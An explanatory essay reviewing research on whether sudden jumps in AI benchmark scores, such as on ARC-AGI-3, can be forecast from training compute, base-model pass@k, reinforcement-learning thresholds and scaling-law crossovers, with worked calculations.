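# Forecasting sudden benchmark jumps from compute and capability trends

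## What it would mean to forecast a benchmark jump

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models. Scores on some benchmarks stay very low for months or years and then rise steeply. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In the spring of 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50% on it (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard test conditions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

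Forecasting an autumn jump in benchmark scores would have required something measurable in the spring that pointed to it. The obvious candidates are the amount of training compute, models' scores before any specialised training, and the scale at which known techniques begin to work.

### Jumps and trends

A method-driven jump is a sharp rise in a benchmark score that comes mainly from a new method of training or inference (running a finished model), rather than from more of the same training. ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles from the same series, is a standard example. Scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Developers enlarged their language models many times over in those years. The ARC Prize Foundation credits the later jump largely to models that reason at length before they answer. With steady improvement, by contrast,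 a score might go from 40% to 47% because the next model had several times more training, and a line through the earlier scores would have predicted roughly 47%.

Emergence, a broader term, means that performance on a task rises above chance after a range of scales at which it was no better than chance, whatever the cause.

The cause of a jump in a real release is often hard to establish, because developers change their methods, data and spending all at once. ARC Prize describes how Astra played the games, using compact symbolic notes on each game's rules, but not how OpenAI trained it, so Astra's rise may or may not be method-driven in the sense above. Changes in testing conditions can also raise scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games without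 retraining, once the test software let it keep its previous reasoning and summarise long histories. An observer who tracked only training would have had no reason to expect this increase.

### What an observer can track

**Training compute** is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training. A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

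A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or data. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), ten times the compute cuts error by 11% and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar relation to a composite capability score built from 38 benchmarks. It assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models that share one training recipe. The average slope across three families of Meta's LLaMA models implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units to the score. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.56 units.

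The restriction to one recipe matters because a new method can shift the line or tilt it. The compute-equivalent gain measures a shift as how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score that the old one reaches with 10²⁵, the gain is ten. If the new method's line has a different slope, the two lines may cross. Suppose one method scores 30% at 10²² FLOP and 40% at 10²⁴, while another scores 5% and 60% at the same amounts of compute. The second method begins to outperform the first near 10²³ FLOP, which is called the crossover. Anyone who compared them only at 10²² FLOP would have dropped the method that does better with more compute.

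Outsiders often cannot see how much compute was used to train a model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled records for 62 selected systems and found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that training FLOP also omits the computation a model uses while answering, which can greatly improve performance.

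**Base-model scores** are the second input. A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained to predict what comes next in text but has had no further training for tasks. It will probably continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it may well follow an exam question with another exam question instead of answering it. Its score on a single attempt can therefore understate what it can produce.

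Researchers get at the rest with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. A known weakness of pass@k is that it gives full credit to right answers reached through wrong reasoning. The problem is worst when k is large. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, for example, blind guessing has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@256 of about 23%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) emphasizes this weakness and proposes counting an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

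The third is **known thresholds**, the compute or base-model levels below which a technique gives no useful gain and above which it does. The most important technique here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that an automatic check finds correct. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to the problem 17 × 24. A program compares each final number with 408, and training makes the solutions that end in 408 more likely and the others less likely. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3.

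Such a method might have a threshold. The common variants compare each attempt at a problem with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group of sixteen failures. To learn a behaviour such as checking its own work, it needs groups in which at least one attempt uses that behaviour and succeeds. If 1% of attempts do so, about one in seven groups of sixteen will include such an attempt. If 0.01% do, the developer has to run about 625 groups, on average, to get one.

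The second reason is theoretical. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which success depends on how often the base model already picks the correct step. Training reinforces that step if its probability is above a threshold, but otherwise can reinforce flawed routes that sometimes reach the right answer, leaving the model stuck there. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point informally, using the example of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. This kind of training seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in it.

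Researchers disagree about what the training adds when it works. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test. If, for example, pass@1 rises from 5% to 50% while pass@256 stays at 60%, the training has mostly made the model more likely to find answers it could already produce. If pass@256 rises too, the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach. The first outcome would help forecasters, because they could use the base model's pass@k as a rough ceiling on the jump before anyone ran the training.

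### What makes a forecast testable

In July 2026, just after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the newsletter writer Alberto extended the line on the chart in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and concluded, with some irony, that the benchmark "will be saturated by the end of the year". The forecast names a benchmark and a date but doesn't specify the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. By then the forecast had come true on the second harness but remained open on the standard one. It also gives no probability, which matters because a failed forecast made with 95% confidence should be treated differently from one made with 55%.

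A testable forecast therefore specifies the benchmark's version and test conditions, the score that will count as a jump, a date or compute level, and a probability. The version matters because a revision can change how far apart models score. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, revised its test suite in January 2026. Costa compared the seven systems with results on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The revision had apparently stretched the differences between models, in addition to any shift that affected them all. If a forecast were fitted to the old version and scored on the new one, that stretch would look like progress.

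Whether a forecast is useful also depends on its lead time and the rate of false alarms. Lead time is how far ahead of the jump the forecast comes, measured in time, training steps or multiples of compute. A false alarm is a forecast of a jump that does not happen.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that a rule can accurately rank models by when they will gain an ability and still give little warning. The experiment tested two rules for predicting when each of 30 very small language models, identical except for their random starting point, would learn to continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. One rule used the training error, and the other used an internal component that forms before the ability does. Both ranked the models in almost exactly the right order, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. But the rule based on the internal component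 gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, while the one based on training error gave 50, when the ability was already arriving.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires cases in which no jump happens, and Howe had to build them. The rule raised no alarms on ten models trained on text without any repetition, where the ability could not form. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the internal component was useful for a different purpose, and the same rule raised a false alarm on all ten models that could not acquire the ability. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, raised none. This is a single-author preprint about toy models, and its results provide little evidence about large ones. The same kind of test is still useful for large models, because a warning sign that preceded every past jump may never have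 been tested on a case where the sign appeared and no jump followed.

By contrast, Ho and colleagues' method detects accelerations but does not forecast them. On simulated data, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress two to three months after the doubling began. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for closer investigation, which seems right.

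A forecaster also has to say whether they are predicting that a jump will happen, when it will happen or how large it will be. People often confuse these. A forecaster can be nearly certain that some technique will eventually lift a benchmark and have no idea of the year. Calculating a date from a compute threshold also requires a growth rate. If a technique needs 100 times today's compute and compute grows four- to sixfold a year, the wait is between 2.6 and 3.3 years. A tenfold error in the threshold, which is not large for this kind of estimate, moves the date by 1.3 to 1.7 years.

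A forecast can get the size of a jump wrong even if it gets everything else right. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that a model able to solve the games might still need many more moves than a person. The benchmark squares efficiency, so a model that solved every level with three times the human number of moves would score about 11%. Astra, with the second harness, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A forecaster who shared ARC Prize's expectation could have foreseen that models would soon solve the games and still have underestimated the score by a factor of nine.

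### Competing expectations

Researchers "disagree on how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will help. They disagree because they have different views of what causes jumps.

One view is that the techniques are mostly known already and need more scale to work. This view builds on the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which Hooker paraphrases as saying that throwing more compute at a problem has consistently beaten attempts to build in human knowledge of the domain. Deep neural networks fit the pattern, since in Hooker's account they began to work only when graphics chips made deeper networks practical to train. Forecasters who expect the pattern to continue would list the techniques that fail today, estimate the compute or base-model level each one needs, and use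 the compute trend to estimate when each will work. This goes further than Sutton, whose lesson is about which methods win in the long run, not when.

Others expect most jumps to turn out to be smooth progress that coarse scoring hides. In the model of Ho and colleagues, a system's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how tightly the tasks cluster around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. For illustration, if D is 2, α is 6, and capability grows steadily from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the score goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50% and 95%. The squared scoring of ARC-AGI-3 can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model cuts its moves on a level from four times the human number to twice that number, and then matches it, its score on that level goes from 6% to 25% to 100%. If this is how most jumps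 arise, an observer should look for a finer measure of the same ability and extrapolate that.

The third expectation is that nobody can list the decisive methods in advance. Hooker writes that breakthroughs are "by definition hard to predict", and adds that a new architecture can change the relation between compute and performance, so a curve fitted before convolutional networks transformed image recognition in 2012 was unlikely to hold afterward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a break. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses a forecasting model with separate curves for progress in base models and in reasoning, each of which eventually flattens. The forecast then depends on whether one expects another breakthrough as large as reasoning. On this view,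 compute trends can help project progress from existing methods but cannot predict when the next one will arrive.

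## Experiments on when reinforcement learning begins to work

Reinforcement learning can fail and then succeed on the same task because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the group's average. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, the success gets +0.9375 and each failure gets −0.0625, so the update makes the successful attempt more likely. If all sixteen fail, or all sixteen succeed, every attempt gets 0.

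A developer can therefore estimate, before training, how much the model will have to learn from. If the base model succeeds on any one attempt with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is the model's pass@N. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ],

where qᵢ is the chance per attempt on group i's problem.

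Suppose a run needs 35 successful groups of N = 16 attempts each. If a model's q is 0.001 on every problem, about 1.6% of groups succeed and the run needs about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. If a second model's q is 0.0001, the run needs about 21,900 groups, or 350,000 attempts. A developer who always stopped after 5,000 groups would conclude that the method works on the first model and fails on the second.

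A modest improvement in the base model can produce that tenfold difference in q. If a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right independently 40% of the time, q is about 0.0001. At 50% per step, q is about 0.001. The model's score on whole problems would round to zero in both cases, but reinforcement learning might stall at 40% and succeed at 50%.

### A count that predicts take-off

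Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this count in a text puzzle where they could control q. An obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit from a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key works four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. An ideal player's belief that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and to 57% after two, when the hammer becomes more likely to work than the key.

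The researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on 9 million written-out games. They varied how often the players in those games switched tools in time, which set how often the base model did so. Across the base models, this rate ranged from about one in 23 decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, normally for 102,400 attempts. A run "took off" if the model learned to switch on more than half of nine test rules, each of which pairs an obstacle with its usual tool.

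Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and only 19 fell in between. When the switch appeared at most once in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs began to learn the rules. Training did harm in those runs because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

Across 400 runs, the expected number of successful groups predicted which ones would take off. In this experiment a successful group is one in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. About 10 expected groups gave a one-in-ten chance of take-off, 35 gave even odds and 80 gave nine in ten. The fitted curve is

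P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)),

where D is the expected number of successful groups. The threshold is therefore a band about eight times wide. Near the middle of it, two runs with the same settings can end differently, so a single failed attempt at a new technique is weak evidence that the technique doesn't work.

The number of groups predicted whether a run would take off better than the number of attempts did. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off when the researchers split the 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Groups of 256 cover only 400 problems, and about 20 of those would have a changed lock, so the model could learn the switch from at most about 20 groups, however many of their attempts won. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs took off.

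A larger budget also made it possible to learn the switch that occurred once in 232 decisions, which no run had learned before. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, so the earlier failures had come from too small a budget. The curve predicted 15.1 successes, but the match is weaker evidence for the curve than it looks, because the curve was fitted to all 400 runs, apparently including these 20. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a 50% chance of learning would take about 40 times the original budget.

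Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of the tests under twelve changes to their training recipe to see whether the count depended on it. This gave 910 runs, 840 with a changed recipe and 70 with the original. In every setting, the count of groups predicted take-off better than a count of attempts or of distinct problems. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised the number of groups needed two- to threefold, and a strong penalty for drifting from the base model raised it by about half. Varying model size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference. Within that range, a larger model apparently learns no more from each success, so it would need a higher q to have an advantage.

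These models are tiny, and the figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this recipe. A curve fitted to all the recipes failed to predict results for settings outside the fitted range, including new model sizes. The researchers also evaluated OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but its final version won only 60% of the ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid moves. They could not run the reinforcement learning test on it, so the count remains untested on a large pre-trained model.

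The formula also treats q as fixed, although q rises during training. After 100 training steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model saw eight times. Runs with many repeats took off more often than the count predicted, so the count is a lower bound for those runs.

A forecaster who wanted to use the count on a real model would first have to measure q. In the puzzle, the researchers could calculate the probability of each move exactly, but with long free-form solutions the forecaster would have to estimate q by sampling. If q is 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten successes, enough to estimate q to within roughly a third. That is still fewer than the 350,000 attempts in the example above, and the forecaster can do the sampling before anyone commits to a training run.

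Larger models show the same plateau followed by a jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a long period with little signal and then an abrupt rise in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-14B on programming tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the pattern mathematically for tasks with many steps. Until the model can reliably produce a whole correct chain of steps, its few rewards come mainly from lucky guesses, which give no useful direction. The reward stays near zero until just before the rise, so watching the reward alone would give little warning.

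### Starting from successive checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how much pre-training a model needs before reinforcement learning helps. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They ran GRPO separately from each checkpoint until performance stopped improving. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

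Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pre-training. At 4 billion tokens, the base model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 18%. By the usual rule of thumb, that checkpoint had used about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 8% of the compute for the full pre-training run. A trend line through base-model scores would not have predicted the score after reinforcement learning.

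A model that scores 2% can still give the algorithm plenty to learn from, because it attempts each problem many times. Bansal and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts. If the model had a 2% chance of solving every training problem on each attempt, 48% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. The real share was probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty and the model almost never solves the hardest ones.

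The 18% comes from a favourable seed, the random starting point for a training run. On some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, other seeds failed to improve. At 4 billion tokens, a good and a bad seed had nearly identical training-reward curves, but on GSM8K the bad seed barely improved with one attempt and got worse with 32. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens. This resembles the puzzle experiment, where runs near the threshold could succeed or fail, though Bansal and colleagues did not count successful groups. For forecasting, 4 billion tokens is better treated as the point where the method can work, and 10 billion as the point where it works reliably.

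In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) produced a much sharper jump. They trained small models to work out the parity of 50 bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A quarter of the training examples showed the working step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, the model's accuracy was still 50%, no better than guessing, when it always chose its most probable next token (greedy decoding). With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately, although runs that started from too early a checkpoint could fail.

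The base model already showed signs of this when the researchers sampled its answers at random, but not under greedy decoding. In about a quarter of the samples, it wrote out the steps and got the right answer. In the rest it guessed, with a 50% chance of being right, so its sampled accuracy was about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

A simplified version of the training shows how the jump arises. Each round keeps only correct answers, which doubles the odds that the model will write out the steps. Once the model writes them out more than a third of the time, the step-by-step answer becomes its default, and greedy accuracy goes from 50% to 100%. A model that starts at 1% takes six rounds to get there, and its benchmark score stays at 50% until then, even though the odds rise steadily. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this training works efficiently in a simplified model, provided that worked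 examples do not become exponentially rarer as the number of bits grows. They saw a similar rise, from about 0% to 100%, when small models learned to multiply two five-digit numbers.

### What compute alone leaves out

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning helped the 1-billion-parameter model less. To increase the gain, Bansal and colleagues pre-trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and another 1-billion-parameter model with an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. The model trained on the extra mathematical text gained substantially more.

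The model with extra mathematics gained more from the method than the larger model, although it took less than a third of the compute to pre-train (about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against about 1.2 × 10²¹). It had seen more of the relevant text, which a total FLOP figure does not measure. Someone forecasting from compute alone would have expected the larger model to gain more.

It can also be hard to tell from total compute how much reinforcement learning a developer did. In the example with q = 0.0001, if each of the 350,000 attempts is 1,000 tokens long and the model has 1 billion parameters, generating the attempts and training on them would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 1% of the compute for pre-training the model on 50 billion tokens. Cutting the number of attempts by a factor of ten could turn a probable success into a probable failure, but it would hardly change an outside estimate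 of total training compute.

Within one training recipe, compute still helps predict when reinforcement learning will work. Later checkpoints had higher base scores and no longer failed on unlucky seeds. But reinforcement learning depends on how often the model succeeds and how many attempts it gets, and compute is only a proxy for those. It becomes an unreliable proxy when a developer changes the data, and outsiders often cannot see such changes. Predicting when a model will reach a threshold would require forecasting the growth of q as well as compute.

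### When a bigger budget would not help

In the puzzle, more attempts eventually solved the problem, but *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* gives a case where they would not. A model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two more digits. The check accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" only when the prompt was 1. A model that always writes 1 therefore passes every time, while one that always writes 2 passes half the time.

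Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability p at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore makes 1 more likely only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Below that threshold, each round of training makes the right digit, 1, rarer, until the model always writes 2 and scores 50%.

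The base model's score would mislead a forecaster here. At p = 0.1, the model is right 41.5% of the time before training and 50% after. At p = 0.4, it starts lower, at 34%, but reaches 100% because more of its initial successes come from the method that always works. Counting successful groups would not help unless the forecaster also checked how they succeeded.

The proof assumes unlimited samples, so a model that starts on the wrong side cannot succeed by chance, and the check is designed to reward a bad strategy half the time. It is unknown how often real tasks reward bad strategies in this way. According to the paper, typical reasoning problems are probably easier because each correct step raises the chance of a correct answer. The paper proves that when this advantage is large enough throughout, the number of training rounds grows only with the square of the number of steps. For parity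 problems with no such advantage, the number can grow exponentially.

### Whether the method only sharpens

These experiments leave open whether successful training adds new abilities or only makes the base model's occasional successes more reliable. The base model's pass@k would limit the jump only in the second case.

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues in 2025. As Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, summarises their work, trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts, but the base models often caught up when both had many. Newer experiments point the same way:

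- *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those figures would fit 20 and then 19 solved problems out of 30, in which case the whole fall is one problem.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples. It had already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, however, so they tell us little about problems that were nearly out of reach.
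- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked at physics and competition mathematics. Where the base model often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished. Where it had enough tokens, the gain came from reliability. Training rarely solved problems that the base model had failed in all eight tries.

Bansal and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Pass@32 fell slightly only when they had first trained the model on worked solutions, as developers usually do. They suspect that the earlier training causes the sharpening, because the model has already seen how to solve the same questions. *KARL* (2026) also reports gains, after training a model to search for information over many steps. The best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of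 sixteen by the original model.

Neither result shows that the model learned something it could never have produced before. If training only sharpened the model, raising its chance of success on every problem from 5% to 50%, the base model's pass@16 would be 56% and the trained model's pass@2 would be 75%, the same pattern as in *KARL*. Telling the two views apart requires values of k large enough for the base model's curve to flatten, and 16 or 32 attempts may be too few.

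Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model that samples from its full range of tokens gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Qu avoids this problem by asking whether the base model produces complete solutions often enough for training to find them within a feasible budget.

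Qu also distinguishes complete solutions from their component skills, since a model may be able to carry out two operations separately but almost never combine them. In earlier work that Qu cites, reinforcement learning taught models to combine functions they had only seen separately. In Qu's experiments on synthetic tasks with three small language models, models that could carry out every part reliably still failed to improve if they never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest amount of direct training on combinations gave them some initial successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

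This fits the puzzle experiment, where Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed sharpening below the threshold and a newly learned general skill above it. In one run the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned in general to try the other tool. Estimating a ceiling separately for each problem would have missed this gain.

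For a forecaster, the ceiling set by the base model's pass@k depends on k. A solution with q = 0.0001 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so a pass@256 test would usually record the problem as unsolvable. A training run with hundreds of thousands of attempts on similar problems could still find the solution and reinforce it. The ceiling also applies only to training on the model's own attempts. Learning from a stronger model's solutions can raise pass@k at large k, according to work reviewed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

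### How well pass@k predicts the gain

Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. They suggest measuring pass@k beforehand as a low-compute test of whether the training will be worthwhile. Work that Qu cites supports using a large k. Models that scored higher after training on worked solutions sometimes scored lower after reinforcement learning, and pass@k at large k predicted the final scores much better.

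But predicting a final score is easier than predicting a gain, since a model that starts ahead will often stay ahead even if training adds the same amount to every model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 training runs on two base models, each with about 1.5 billion parameters. On problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts, its success rate had a rank correlation with the gain of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other.

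Independent runs on the same base model improved similar sets of problems, consistently enough that a perfect predictor of the gains could have reached a correlation of about 0.9. Together, all the signals that Duan could measure before training, including a larger model's success rate, explained 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains, and 54% and 58% of that in final accuracy. The success rate may have been a weak predictor partly because the problems covered a narrow range, with differences like 1% versus 8% rather than 1% versus 80%. A benchmark-wide average could also be easier to predict than results on single problems.

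The best predictor of a new training run's gains was the gains from one existing run on the same base model. Their average correlation was 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance signals combined. This is of limited use for forecasting a first success, because someone must already have made the method work on that base model. Results from a different base model are a poor substitute, since the gains of Duan's two base models had a correlation of only 0.25 on problems that both sometimes solved.

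## Experiments on when one training method overtakes another

A training method that overtakes the established one only at large compute budgets looks worse in small experiments. Forecasting when it will take over requires extrapolating both methods' results to budgets at which nobody has compared them. Most experiments on this question measure loss, a model's average error in predicting text, rather than benchmark scores.

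### Where two scaling laws cross

Loss has a floor, because no model can predict every next word. Researchers estimate the floor and subtract it, and what remains is the reducible loss. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is A·C^(−a) and the new method's is B·C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The new method's loss then falls faster. The two are equal when C^(b − a) = B/A, so the crossover is at

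C* = (B/A)^(1/(b − a)).

It is often easier to start from a pilot experiment at compute C₀. If the new method's reducible loss there is r times the old method's, the ratio at any other compute is r·(C/C₀)^(−(b − a)). Setting this to 1 gives

C*/C₀ = r^(1/(b − a)).

If the new method is 5% worse in the pilot, r is 1.05. If its exponent is better by 0.01, it catches up at 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 times the pilot compute. If its exponent is better by only 0.005, it catches up at 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000 times. The table converts these multiples into years for a developer whose compute budget starts at the pilot scale and grows fivefold a year, which is close to the historical rate for the largest models.

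| Exponent advantage | Crossover, as a multiple of pilot compute | Years until crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 17,000 | 6.1 |
| 0.010 | 130 | 3.0 |
| 0.015 | 26 | 2.0 |
| 0.020 | 11 | 1.5 |

Real pilots use a small fraction of a developer's budget. If a developer's budget already covered 1,000 times the pilot compute, every date in the table would come 4.3 years earlier. With an advantage of 0.01, the new method would already be worth using, and with 0.005 it would be worth using in 1.8 years. The two dates would still be three years apart.

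To get the three-year date right to within six months, a forecaster would need to know that the exponent advantage lies between about 0.0086 and 0.0120, even if everything else were exact. If the new method is 4% or 6% worse in the pilot instead of 5%, the crossover moves to 50 or 340 times the pilot compute, which makes the date seven months earlier or later. To give a useful date, the forecaster therefore needs to know the difference in exponents to roughly the third decimal place and the difference in loss to well under one percentage point.

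A crossover does not produce a jump by itself. The two methods have equal loss at the crossover compute, C*, and with an exponent advantage of 0.01, the new method's reducible loss is only 2.3% lower at ten times that compute. A developer who switched at the crossover would see a slight bend in the trend. A sudden gain occurs only if the developer switches late or the benchmark responds steeply to small changes in loss.

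The same algebra shows why a single compute-equivalent gain can mislead. If C is the compute that the old method uses, the gain is

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − a/b).

The gain is below 1 before the crossover and keeps growing after it. It is the same at every scale only when the exponents are equal.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this function for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest change of architecture in recent language modelling. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Transformers, which process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, then replaced them.

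The researchers first swapped individual components of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older versions. Every swap changed the compute needed to reach a fixed loss by less than a factor of two. For example, modern position encodings reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original kind, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the newer components reduced it by a factor of 7.9. A forecaster who multiplied the separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, nearly three times the actual gain.

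They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Undoing four of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

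These models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, but the line fitted to the LSTMs reaches the lower of the two losses only at roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the factor of 29 therefore appears to rest partly on extrapolation.

The published coefficients, 86.2 for the Transformer and 39.7 for the LSTM, also imply that the fitted lines cross near 10¹³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin. Neither architecture would have learned much at that scale. If the lines hold that far down, the Transformer would have been ahead in any experiment large enough to be useful, and its advantage appeared suddenly in 2017 because it was invented long after available compute had passed the crossover, at a date that no compute trend could have predicted.

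Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. This is tens of thousands of times more compute than their largest runs used. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7 from a better division of compute between model size and training text
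- about 2.6 from everything else they counted

The first two factors depend on scale. They account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier analysis of hundreds of historical models, estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is 6.5 times the reconstruction's total.

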